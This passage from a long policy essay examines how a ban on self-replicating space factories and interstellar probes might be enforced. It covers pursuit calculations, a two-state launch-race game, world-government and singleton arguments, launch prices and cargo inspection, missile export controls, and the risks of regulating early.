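Using force would also raise legal problems. The UN Charter, which applies in space under Article III of the Outer Space Treaty, forbids the use of force against other states except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Mining an asteroid is not an armed attack, so self-defence would not justify destroying a factory for doing it. A country that destroyed one might have to compensate its owner, and the owner's government might retaliate.

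A replicator treaty could reduce these problems if its parties consented to enforcement in advance. In 2004 Liberia and Panama, which register many of the world's merchant ships, agreed to procedures for the United States to board their ships if it suspected them of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Parties to a replicator treaty could, for example, agree to let other parties disable any unapproved replicator on their registries. Such a clause would not bind a country that stayed out of the treaty.

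An orbital data centre would be easier to deal with after launch, because it does not multiply and still depends on ground stations.

### Chasing an interstellar probe

If a probe leaves the Solar System at 10% of the speed of light and a pursuer follows ten years later at 12%, the pursuer starts one light-year behind and gains 0.02 light-years each year. It catches up after 50 years, 6 light-years from Earth, which is farther than the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, at 4.2 light-years.

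In general, if the probe travels at speed *v*, and the pursuer leaves *T* years later at speed *w*, the chase lasts:

*vT* / (*w* − *v*)

To catch the probe before it reached Proxima Centauri, the pursuer would need at least these speeds:

| Pursuer's delay | Minimum speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 11% |
| 10 years | 13% |
| 20 years | 19% |
| 30 years | 34% |
| 40 years | Impossible |

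The pursuer would not need a weapon, because at a closing speed of 6,000 kilometres per second, each kilogram of its mass would hit with the energy of about 4,300 tonnes of TNT. Finding the target would be the hard part. If the probe changed its sideways speed by just 1 kilometre per second when the chase began, after 50 years it would be 1.6 billion kilometres off its predicted course, which is farther than Saturn is from the Sun.

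Given these numbers, stopping the probe before launch is the better option, but enforcers might still have time to stop it afterwards if it replicates slowly. A probe that stopped at Proxima Centauri would arrive about three years before the pursuer in the original example. If its factories doubled in number every year, there would be about eight when the pursuer arrived. At the 500-year pace of Freitas's factory, copying would barely have begun. However, a pursuer that had to search the system would need enough fuel to slow down.

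A slow probe would be even easier to catch. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometres per second and would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri. A pursuer that left a century later at 300 kilometres per second would catch up in six years. Stone similarly argues that the first interstellar settlers would probably travel slowly and would not immediately move on to another star, so a later mission could overtake them and invite them to join a system of government. Stone concedes that the settlers might be able to defend themselves.

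Inside the Solar System, enforcers who fail to stop a launch can still succeed later if an interceptor arrives while there are only a few factories, probably close together.

### How far a first breach could spread

A civilisation with far more energy could launch self-replicating probes that would be almost impossible to catch. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly such a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They were studying why nobody has seen aliens, not how to enforce a ban, but their results show how much damage a single breach could do.

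Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where it becomes more solar collectors. Those collectors send back power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- the collectors deliver a third of the energy that reaches them;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off Mercury;
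- turning the material into working collectors takes five years;
- half of the planet is usable.

On these assumptions, the machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and surround the Sun with collectors. They would remove most of the mass in the last four years, so the project might look like an ordinary mining operation until then.

Electromagnetic launchers would then fire the probes. Each probe would contain a 30-gram replicator and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The launch times assume that the collectors' entire output goes to the launchers:

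| Rocket | Share of light speed | Galaxies targeted | Probes | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large structure that makes more acorns. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, while their replicator would have to start from bare rock. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, closer to the weight of Freitas's factory, the launches would take 938 years with fission rockets and 11,400 years with fusion rockets.

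The estimate also depends heavily on dust, since hitting a grain at 99% of light speed could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 antimatter probes to each galaxy so that at least one should arrive. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, and by their formula, ten times as much dust would mean sending about 700 trillion probes for the most distant galaxies. They name the dust and the rockets' efficiency as the weakest parts of the design.

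Even if the estimate is too optimistic, enforcers would have to act before the energy supply existed. At the paper's assumed launcher efficiency of 50%, accelerating one fission probe would take about a year and a half of the world's current energy use. The finished collectors could supply that energy in eight millionths of a second. A ban limited to interstellar launches would let someone build the collectors legally, leaving other countries almost no time to react once they were finished.

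Recalling the probes would be no easier than chasing them. A radio command sent one year after launch would need 99 years to reach a probe travelling at 99% of light speed. The probes would also leave in every direction at once instead of spreading slowly from star to star, so enforcers could not wait for them along a frontier.

### Why two states might launch anyway

Two states may both want a ban and still break it because neither trusts the other. Suppose each can hold back or launch, and values the results as follows (the first number in each cell is for state A, the second for state B):

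| | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A launches** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are made up, but their order matters. Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other launches, because the rival might then claim everything within reach.

Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B will launch. Holding back is worth 4(1 − *q*) to A on average, and launching is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. Holding back is therefore better only if *q* is below one third. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will launch, A should launch first, even though A would rather nobody did. B can reason the same way, and each state's preparations will make the other more afraid.

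Detection changes the outcome. Suppose each state has a probability *d* of discovering the other's plans in time to launch as well. A state that held back would then have some protection, and a state that launched would be less likely to gain a lead. Holding back is now better if *q* is below:

(1 + *d*) / (3 − *d*)

Shared benefits also help enforce the ban. The states might run a lunar base together, or plan a joint probe to launch once both agree it is safe, and either would lose its share by breaking the ban. In the table, these benefits raise the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 6.

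| Change to the game | Highest *q* at which holding back is better |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 50% chance of timely detection | 60% |
| 90% chance of timely detection | 90% |
| Shared benefits | 60% |
| Shared benefits and 50% chance of timely detection | 78% |

Delaying a state's preparations gives its rivals more time to notice them and respond. Suppose a state has a 20% chance each year of noticing its rival's preparations and needs four years to respond. If the preparations take ten years, the state must notice them within the first six, and has a 74% chance of doing so. If they take five years, it must notice them in the first year, and the chance falls to 20%. Export controls and compulsory testing would both lengthen the preparations.

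Restraint is harder to maintain if launching alone is worth more than mutual restraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that the first arrivals might keep a star system forever, which suggests that it could be. If launching alone is worth 5 instead of 3, and neither state can detect the other's plans, each does better by launching, regardless of what the other does. Mutual restraint becomes stable again only if the chance of timely detection is above one in three.

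The threat in this game is itself dangerous, because the state that detects a launch responds by launching its own rocket. Disabling the first rocket on the ground would be safer for everyone else but could start a war.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a similar game between alien civilisations. Each would be content to leave the universe empty but fears that another will seize it, so each minimises its risk by spreading first. Those civilisations may be too far apart to detect one another's plans in time. Two states on Earth can watch each other and negotiate, so they have a much better chance of avoiding such a race.

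### Whether a lasting ban needs a single authority

Agreements become harder to maintain over time and as the number of independent actors grows, so some writers expect that only a dominant authority could enforce a permanent ban.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could still leave most decisions to the people living under it. Bostrom lists a wasteful race to colonise space among the problems a singleton could prevent. By his definition, a world government is not a singleton if independent colonies exist within reach of Earth, so a government that wanted to remain a singleton would have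 its own reasons to control who left.

The economist Robin Hanson predicts that a world government would use such control to forbid interstellar settlement. His paper *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* describes a government that has already restricted population growth, economic competition and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could undo these restrictions, and distance would make them very hard to supervise. Even one colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo the government's success everywhere else, so the simplest policy would be to ban all departures.

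Hanson hopes his forecast is wrong. He argues in *Our Likely Future Filter* that a stable, restrictive world government is the biggest long-term obstacle to spreading through the galaxy, and he thinks this expansion would revive healthy cultural competition. But he also says such a government might want a ban because Earth could soon have to defend itself against the colonists' strange and powerful descendants.

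Stone (2026), in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, considers three ways to enforce limits across a galaxy:

- One powerful enforcer could limit how many resources anyone else may own. The limit would be low enough that nobody else could cause a galaxy-wide disaster or resist the enforcer.
- Many civilisations could agree on the limit and join forces against any that exceeded it.
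- Monitoring equipment could be part of every civilisation's infrastructure. It would look only for dangerous projects, delete all other data and alert others, but have little power of its own.

A limit on resources works better against disasters that take a star's worth of energy to cause than against replicators, because a small seed can grow into something enormous. Stone explicitly assumes for this plan that self-replicating spacecraft are not a threat. The monitoring plan is better suited to replicators because it could reveal construction before the first copy is made. However, it would still need someone nearby with the means to act, and it would miss a replicator released in uninhabited space, where Stone considers such machines hardest to defend against.

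The enforcer would also have to be present wherever a fugitive might go. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could prevent escapes by sending "police probes" to most of the universe first. An authority that used this method to enforce a ban on self-replicating probes would have to launch vast numbers of them itself.

### Tyranny, corruption and drift

A government able to stop every forbidden launch for thousands of years could probably stop political opposition too. Bostrom warns that if a singleton turns bad, the whole civilisation turns bad with it. People can now leave a badly run country, and other countries can overtake it, intervene or provide a better example. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton. Stone sees a "deep tension" between a galactic enforcer and free will, and warns that the enforcer might become corrupt, change its values or cause the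 disaster it was meant to prevent.

The online essay *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* proposes to forbid colonies until a world government exists and has the technology to manage them. But until that government exists, separate states would have to enforce the ban themselves.

Even a well-meaning authority might decay. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* compares governments to large software systems and bodies of law, which tend to become more tangled and harder to change as they age. A world government would also have no outside competitors to punish its mistakes. Hanson leaves open whether it would decay, and asks whether a simple design with few interconnected parts might last longer.

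If an authority had a 1% chance of collapsing or abandoning the ban in any century, the ban would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the ban could face a risk of no more than about 1 in 14,000 per century. One reader of Hanson's forecast objected that none of its outcomes seemed permanent enough to last the half billion years that Earth can still support advanced life.

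Advanced AI might make institutions much more durable. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* warns that such institutions could threaten humanity's whole future if their values were badly chosen and inflexible, although their stability might also help to preserve liberal democracy. If a permanent ban relied on such an institution, it could be as hard to repeal as to break, even if people later learned how to build safe replicators.

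A temporary ban would be much easier to enforce than a permanent one. If the risk of failure were 1% per century, a 100-year agreement would have a 99% chance of lasting its full term. It would not require a world government if the few states able to launch a replicator kept watching one another.

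## Whether control survives cheap launch

A ban is easier to enforce while only a few governments and companies can send a factory into space. Cheap launch could make enforcement harder by letting more groups afford a forbidden mission and by giving inspectors more payloads to check. Either effect could occur without the other. For example, if one company launched far more cargo without lowering its prices, inspectors would have more to check, but nobody new could afford to launch a seed factory.

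### Prices charged and prices promised

SpaceX's standard price for a Falcon 9 flight is $74 million through 2026, according to New Space Economy, a website about the space business. The rocket can lift 22 tonnes to low Earth orbit, at about $3,400 a kilogram, if SpaceX gives up the whole vehicle. SpaceX usually recovers the booster, which cuts the load to about 17.5 tonnes and raises the price to about $4,200 a kilogram. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives a lower range of $2,700 to $3,000 a kilogram and calls it the cheapest on the market by a wide margin.

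These prices are not falling. SpaceX's *Capabilities & Services* (2024) listed the same flight at $69.75 million. On shared flights, the price for a satellite of up to 50 kilograms has risen from $325,000 to $350,000, according to New Space Economy (2026). SpaceX's own costs may well have dropped, but no rival has forced it to pass the savings on.

The forecasts of much lower prices depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th test flight, and released working Starlink internet satellites there (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). On the next flight, in November, SpaceX deployed 26 larger satellites and caught the returning upper stage with the arms of its launch tower, but lost the booster (The Vanguard USA, *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15*, 2026). SpaceX has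 not yet reflown a recovered upper stage or refuelled one in orbit.

The only reported price for a Starship flight is $90 million. Voyager Technologies, which is developing a space station, has agreed to pay it, according to Okafor (2026) in *Voyager's 10-K Accidentally Disclosed the Most Important Number in Space Economics*. Okafor divides this by a capacity of 150 tonnes to get $600 a kilogram. But according to The Space Review, the current version is intended to carry only up to 100 tons, which raises the price to about $900 a kilogram.

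SpaceX's share prospectus promises far more. It puts the historical average at about $18,500 a kilogram and claims that Starship could cut this by 99% or more, to about $185 or less, according to Zou and Burch's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*. The Next Web gives Starship's target as $10 to $100 a kilogram, assuming that a $90 million vehicle flies 100 times. At 100 tonnes a flight, construction alone would cost $9 a kilogram, so a total of $10 would leave $1 for fuel, repairs and staff.

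| Basis | Price per kilogram | 100 tonnes to low orbit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | about $3,000 | $300 million | Current price |
| Voyager's Starship contract | about $900 | $90 million | Reported contract, no flight yet |
| SpaceX's claimed 99% cut | about $200 | $20 million | Forecast |
| Starship's target | $10–100 | $1–10 million | Forecast |

### Who could afford a forbidden mission

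At $200 a kilogram, putting a 100-tonne seed factory in orbit would cost $20 million, which would not deter most companies the way a $300 million launch bill would. Swarm had no such factory, but the $25 million it raised around the time of its fine would have covered the launch.

The factory is likely to cost much more than its launch. NASA's Perseverance rover weighs about a tonne and cost more than $2 billion to develop, or about $2 million a kilogram. A seed factory would have to cost far less per kilogram to make commercial sense. The next table combines hardware and launch costs.

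| Hardware cost per kilogram | Total with launch at $3,000/kg | Total with launch at $200/kg | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $400 million | $120 million | 70% |
| $10,000 | $1.3 billion | $1.02 billion | 22% |
| $100,000 | $10.3 billion | $10.02 billion | 3% |

Only mass-produced satellites cost as little as about $1,000 a kilogram today. For a spacecraft that costs $100,000 a kilogram, a twentieth of the rover's cost per kilogram, the launch price hardly matters.

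A factory that needs rock would also have to go beyond low orbit. To land 100 tonnes on the Moon, a Starship would have to refuel in orbit from other Starships. If that took ten tanker flights, the owner would pay for 11 launches, which would cost $220 million at $20 million each, or $990 million at the price Voyager reportedly agreed to pay. The owner would then have to run the factory for years before it had made a copy of itself.

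For now, therefore, engineering is a bigger barrier than transport. But cheap launch would lower engineering costs too, because designers who can add weight can use ordinary steel and standard parts, and can send a replacement if something breaks. Most of the cost of the first seed would be research. Once a company had developed one for lawful use on the Moon, a thief or a second buyer would pay for the machines but not the research, and the launch price might then determine who could afford them.

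### More cargo, but not more launches

World launch traffic grew quickly through 2025. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* counts 325 orbital launches that year, carrying 4,544 spacecraft. Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026) reports increases over 2024 of about 25% in launches and 54% in spacecraft. Astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, counts 329 launches, the most in any year.

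The number of launches then stopped growing. The Russian news article *Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (2026) reports 279 launches by the end of November 2026, four fewer than at the same point in 2025. Space4Peace's *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025* reports that a SpaceX executive had predicted Falcon launches would peak in 2025 and 2026.

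Cargo could still grow a great deal. Analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson expect 50 to 60 Starship flights a year by the second half of the decade, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Logs Thirteenth Starship Launch, First Starlink V3 Test* (2026). At 100 tonnes per flight, Starship alone would lift 5,000 to 6,000 tonnes a year, about twice what all the world's rockets carried in 2025. Inspectors would have much more cargo to check, but not necessarily more launch sites to visit. A bigger worry is that a single flight could carry an entire seed factory, which random sampling would probably miss.

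Most of the cargo would be easy to check. BryceTech classes 83% of the spacecraft launched in 2025 as communications satellites, and most of these belong to large fleets of nearly identical craft. Inspectors could weigh and X-ray them and look for any that differed from the rest. They would then have about 770 other spacecraft to examine closely, or roughly two a day.

The cost of inspection would become harder to defend as launch prices fell. If inspection cost $50 a kilogram, it would add less than 2% to a launch price of $3,000 a kilogram, but 25% to a price of $200. Companies would complain much more about the 25% increase.

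### Why cheap launch has come from so few firms

BryceTech lists 25 organisations that attempted an orbital launch in 2025, but SpaceX carried about 82% of the total mass. The other 24 together carried fewer than 500 tonnes. SpaceX's share was about the same in 2026, with nearly 2,000 of the 2,400 tonnes launched by mid-October, according to *«Аномалия в матрице»* (2026), another Russian news article. About half of the launches in the first 11 months of 2026 were from Cape Canaveral in Florida or Vandenberg in California.

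The way launch becomes cheap partly explains this concentration. SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, and reusable rockets save money only if they fly often. SpaceX can fill its rockets with its own Starlink satellites, whereas a newcomer would need to find customers. Blue Origin, its closest American rival in heavy rockets, lost a New Glenn in a launch pad explosion in May 2026, as Zou and Burch note.

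Cheaper launches need not make a ban harder to enforce, because customers still have to hand over their cargo at a known site, to a company that could lose its licence. One company launches most of the world's cargo, so a government that wanted to check most of it could start with that company.

Relying on launch companies to enforce a ban has a weakness, because SpaceX is its own largest customer. MoffettNathanson expects Starship to carry mostly SpaceX's own payloads, while outside customers continue to use Falcon 9. No separate launch company would check the payloads SpaceX launches for itself. SpaceX is best placed to enforce a ban, but it also wants to build factories on the Moon, so it may have the most to gain from breaking one.

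Other companies may catch up. Seven private Chinese companies flew eight types of rocket in 2025, according to Aviation Week, and China recovered boosters from two kinds of orbital rocket in the summer of 2026. Small rockets matter less for launching a heavy seed factory, because they would need so many flights. Rocket Lab's Electron lifts up to 300 kilograms, so it would need 334 flights to carry 100 tonnes.

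### What missile controls achieved

Governments have tried to stop rockets from spreading. In 1987 the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement, now with 35 members, to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. The strictest controls cover rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these rockets, and all exports of the factories that make them. The controls include space rockets, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually deliver a warhead.

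The regime worked best on countries that needed foreign help and valued good relations with the United States. Under American pressure, Argentina abandoned its Condor II missile in the early 1990s, and South Africa gave up its space rocket soon afterwards. The regime failed with North Korea, which never joined, built missiles based on Soviet designs, and supplied missiles or missile technology to Iran and Pakistan.

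Seven countries had launched satellites on their own rockets before 1987. Israel, Iran, North Korea and South Korea have done so since, and the German company Isar Aerospace reached orbit from Norway in September 2026. The regime isn't the only reason there have been just five newcomers in 39 years. Building a rocket is expensive, and most countries that want a satellite in orbit pay someone else to launch it. Cheaper launches make that option more attractive, so they could even slow the spread of rocket technology.

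The regime would help a ban on replicators mainly by limiting the number of governments that have to cooperate. It does not control what rockets carry. A company that buys a Falcon 9 flight for its factory receives no missile technology, so the regime would not apply to the sale. Members' commercial interests have also weakened the regime. In January 2025 the United States relaxed its policy so that officials could consider exports of large rockets, including space launchers, to trusted partners case by case.

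### Ways round Earth's launch pads

Control of launches from Earth would matter much less if people could launch from the Moon. They could use a mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that accelerates cargo along a track. SpaceX wants one for its lunar factories. The Moon has no air to slow the cargo and a low escape speed *v* of about 2.4 kilometres per second. Reaching that speed takes *v*²/2 of energy per kilogram, which is 2.9 megajoules, or about 0.8 kilowatt-hours.

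Launching a 100-tonne seed factory in pieces would therefore take about 80 megawatt-hours, or 160 if half the energy were wasted. The 2-megawatt power supply that Ellery allows for a 20-tonne lunar factory could provide 160 megawatt-hours in a little more than three days. If the pieces were accelerated at 100 times Earth's gravity, which sturdy machine parts could survive, the track would be about 3 kilometres long. The owner would not need a rocket to launch the factory from the Moon or, unless governments extended their rules, the kind of launch licence that officials on Earth now issue.

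A mass driver is as fixed as a launch pad and at least as easy to see. Parties to a treaty could require cameras at the loading end or station inspectors at a nearby base. This would add a second place to inspect cargo, though one much harder to reach than a launch pad if its owner refused to cooperate.

Factories already working off-world would weaken launch control even without a mass driver, because only the parts they import would pass through a launch site on Earth. Factories at full closure, meaning they make all their own parts, would import none.

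Shrinking the seed from 100 tonnes to the 70 kilograms of Borgue and Hein's probe would lower the launch bill far more than any price cut SpaceX is likely to offer soon. At the shared-flight rate of $7,000 a kilogram, the probe would cost about $490,000 to launch today. It would still have to travel from Earth orbit to an asteroid, and its copies would need parts from Earth.

A small seed also needs time to grow. If a population doubles in mass every *D* years, the time it takes to grow from mass *m* to mass *M* is:

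*D* × log₂(*M* / *m*)

If its mass doubled every year, a 70-kilogram seed would take about ten and a half years to reach 100 tonnes. Inspectors who missed the launch would have a decade to find the machines before their mass matched that of the larger seed, although the inspectors would be looking for something very small.

### How each instrument would fare

The effect of cheap launch depends on who provides it and how much industry is already in space. The table compares four controls in three situations.

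| Instrument | A few firms offer cheap launch | Many countries offer cheap launch | Industry is already off-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch licensing | Works if inspection grows with cargo | Owners can choose a lenient country | Covers only what leaves Earth |
| Treaty ban | Needs few governments to cooperate | One country outside it can host a launch | Still binds its parties, but breaches are hard to detect |
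| Manufacturing limits | Officials can count imported parts | Import quotas need every launch country | Work until factories can make the critical parts |
| Earth-bound rule | A few licence refusals could stop most data centres | Owners can move to another registry | Fails if factories can make AI chips |

A rule keeping advanced AI on Earth is the most sensitive to launch prices. A replicator needs only one successful delivery, so its owner could afford a high price, but an orbital data centre has to compete with buildings on Earth and needs new satellites every few years. If SpaceX's million satellites weighed a tonne each, launching them would cost $3 trillion at $3,000 a kilogram and $200 billion at $200. High launch prices already do much to keep advanced AI on Earth, but that protection will disappear just as companies gain a strong reason to oppose a rule requiring it.

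### Acting before the industry exists

Supporters of early rules argue that governments should act before companies and armed forces have something to lose. SpaceX has not deployed its AI satellites, and no company yet earns money from factories on the Moon. After a few years of investment, companies in these businesses would have employees, shareholders and military customers who opposed a ban.

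A dispute in California suggests what such opposition might look like. The commander of Vandenberg, a military base, wants to reach 100 launches a year by 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Vandenberg sets record with 72nd launch of 2026* (2026) reports that a state agency, the California Coastal Commission, has asked for more environmental review of the extra flights. SpaceX and the Air Force reply that the commission has no authority over launches from a federal site.

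Negotiations can be difficult even when they start early, because people may already have interests in an industry that does not yet exist. The L5 Society, a group of American enthusiasts for space settlement, campaigned against the Moon Agreement in 1980, when nobody was mining in space. The United States never joined the agreement.

Early rules can also target the wrong technology. The British academic David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. For example, members of the missile regime adopted limits on unmanned aircraft to control cruise missiles, but the limits also covered large surveillance drones that many governments later wanted to buy. In 2020 the United States began to treat slower drones more leniently.

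A replicator rule written today could easily make a similar mistake. If it covered only payloads above 50 tonnes, it would miss Borgue and Hein's probe, and if it covered only machines with a stock of imported chips, it would miss one that ran on Ellery's core memory. It might also burden ordinary lunar factories for decades while the real danger came from a design nobody had thought of.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a way to reduce this risk. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, it defines its ban by purpose, but it also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. In 2019, a year after a Novichok attack in England, the parties added these nerve agents to the lists without renegotiating the treaty. A replicator treaty could likewise ban unapproved self-replication in general terms now and leave the mass limits and lists of critical parts to an annex. The parties would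 still have to agree on each change, and by then some might have lunar factories they want to protect from stricter limits.
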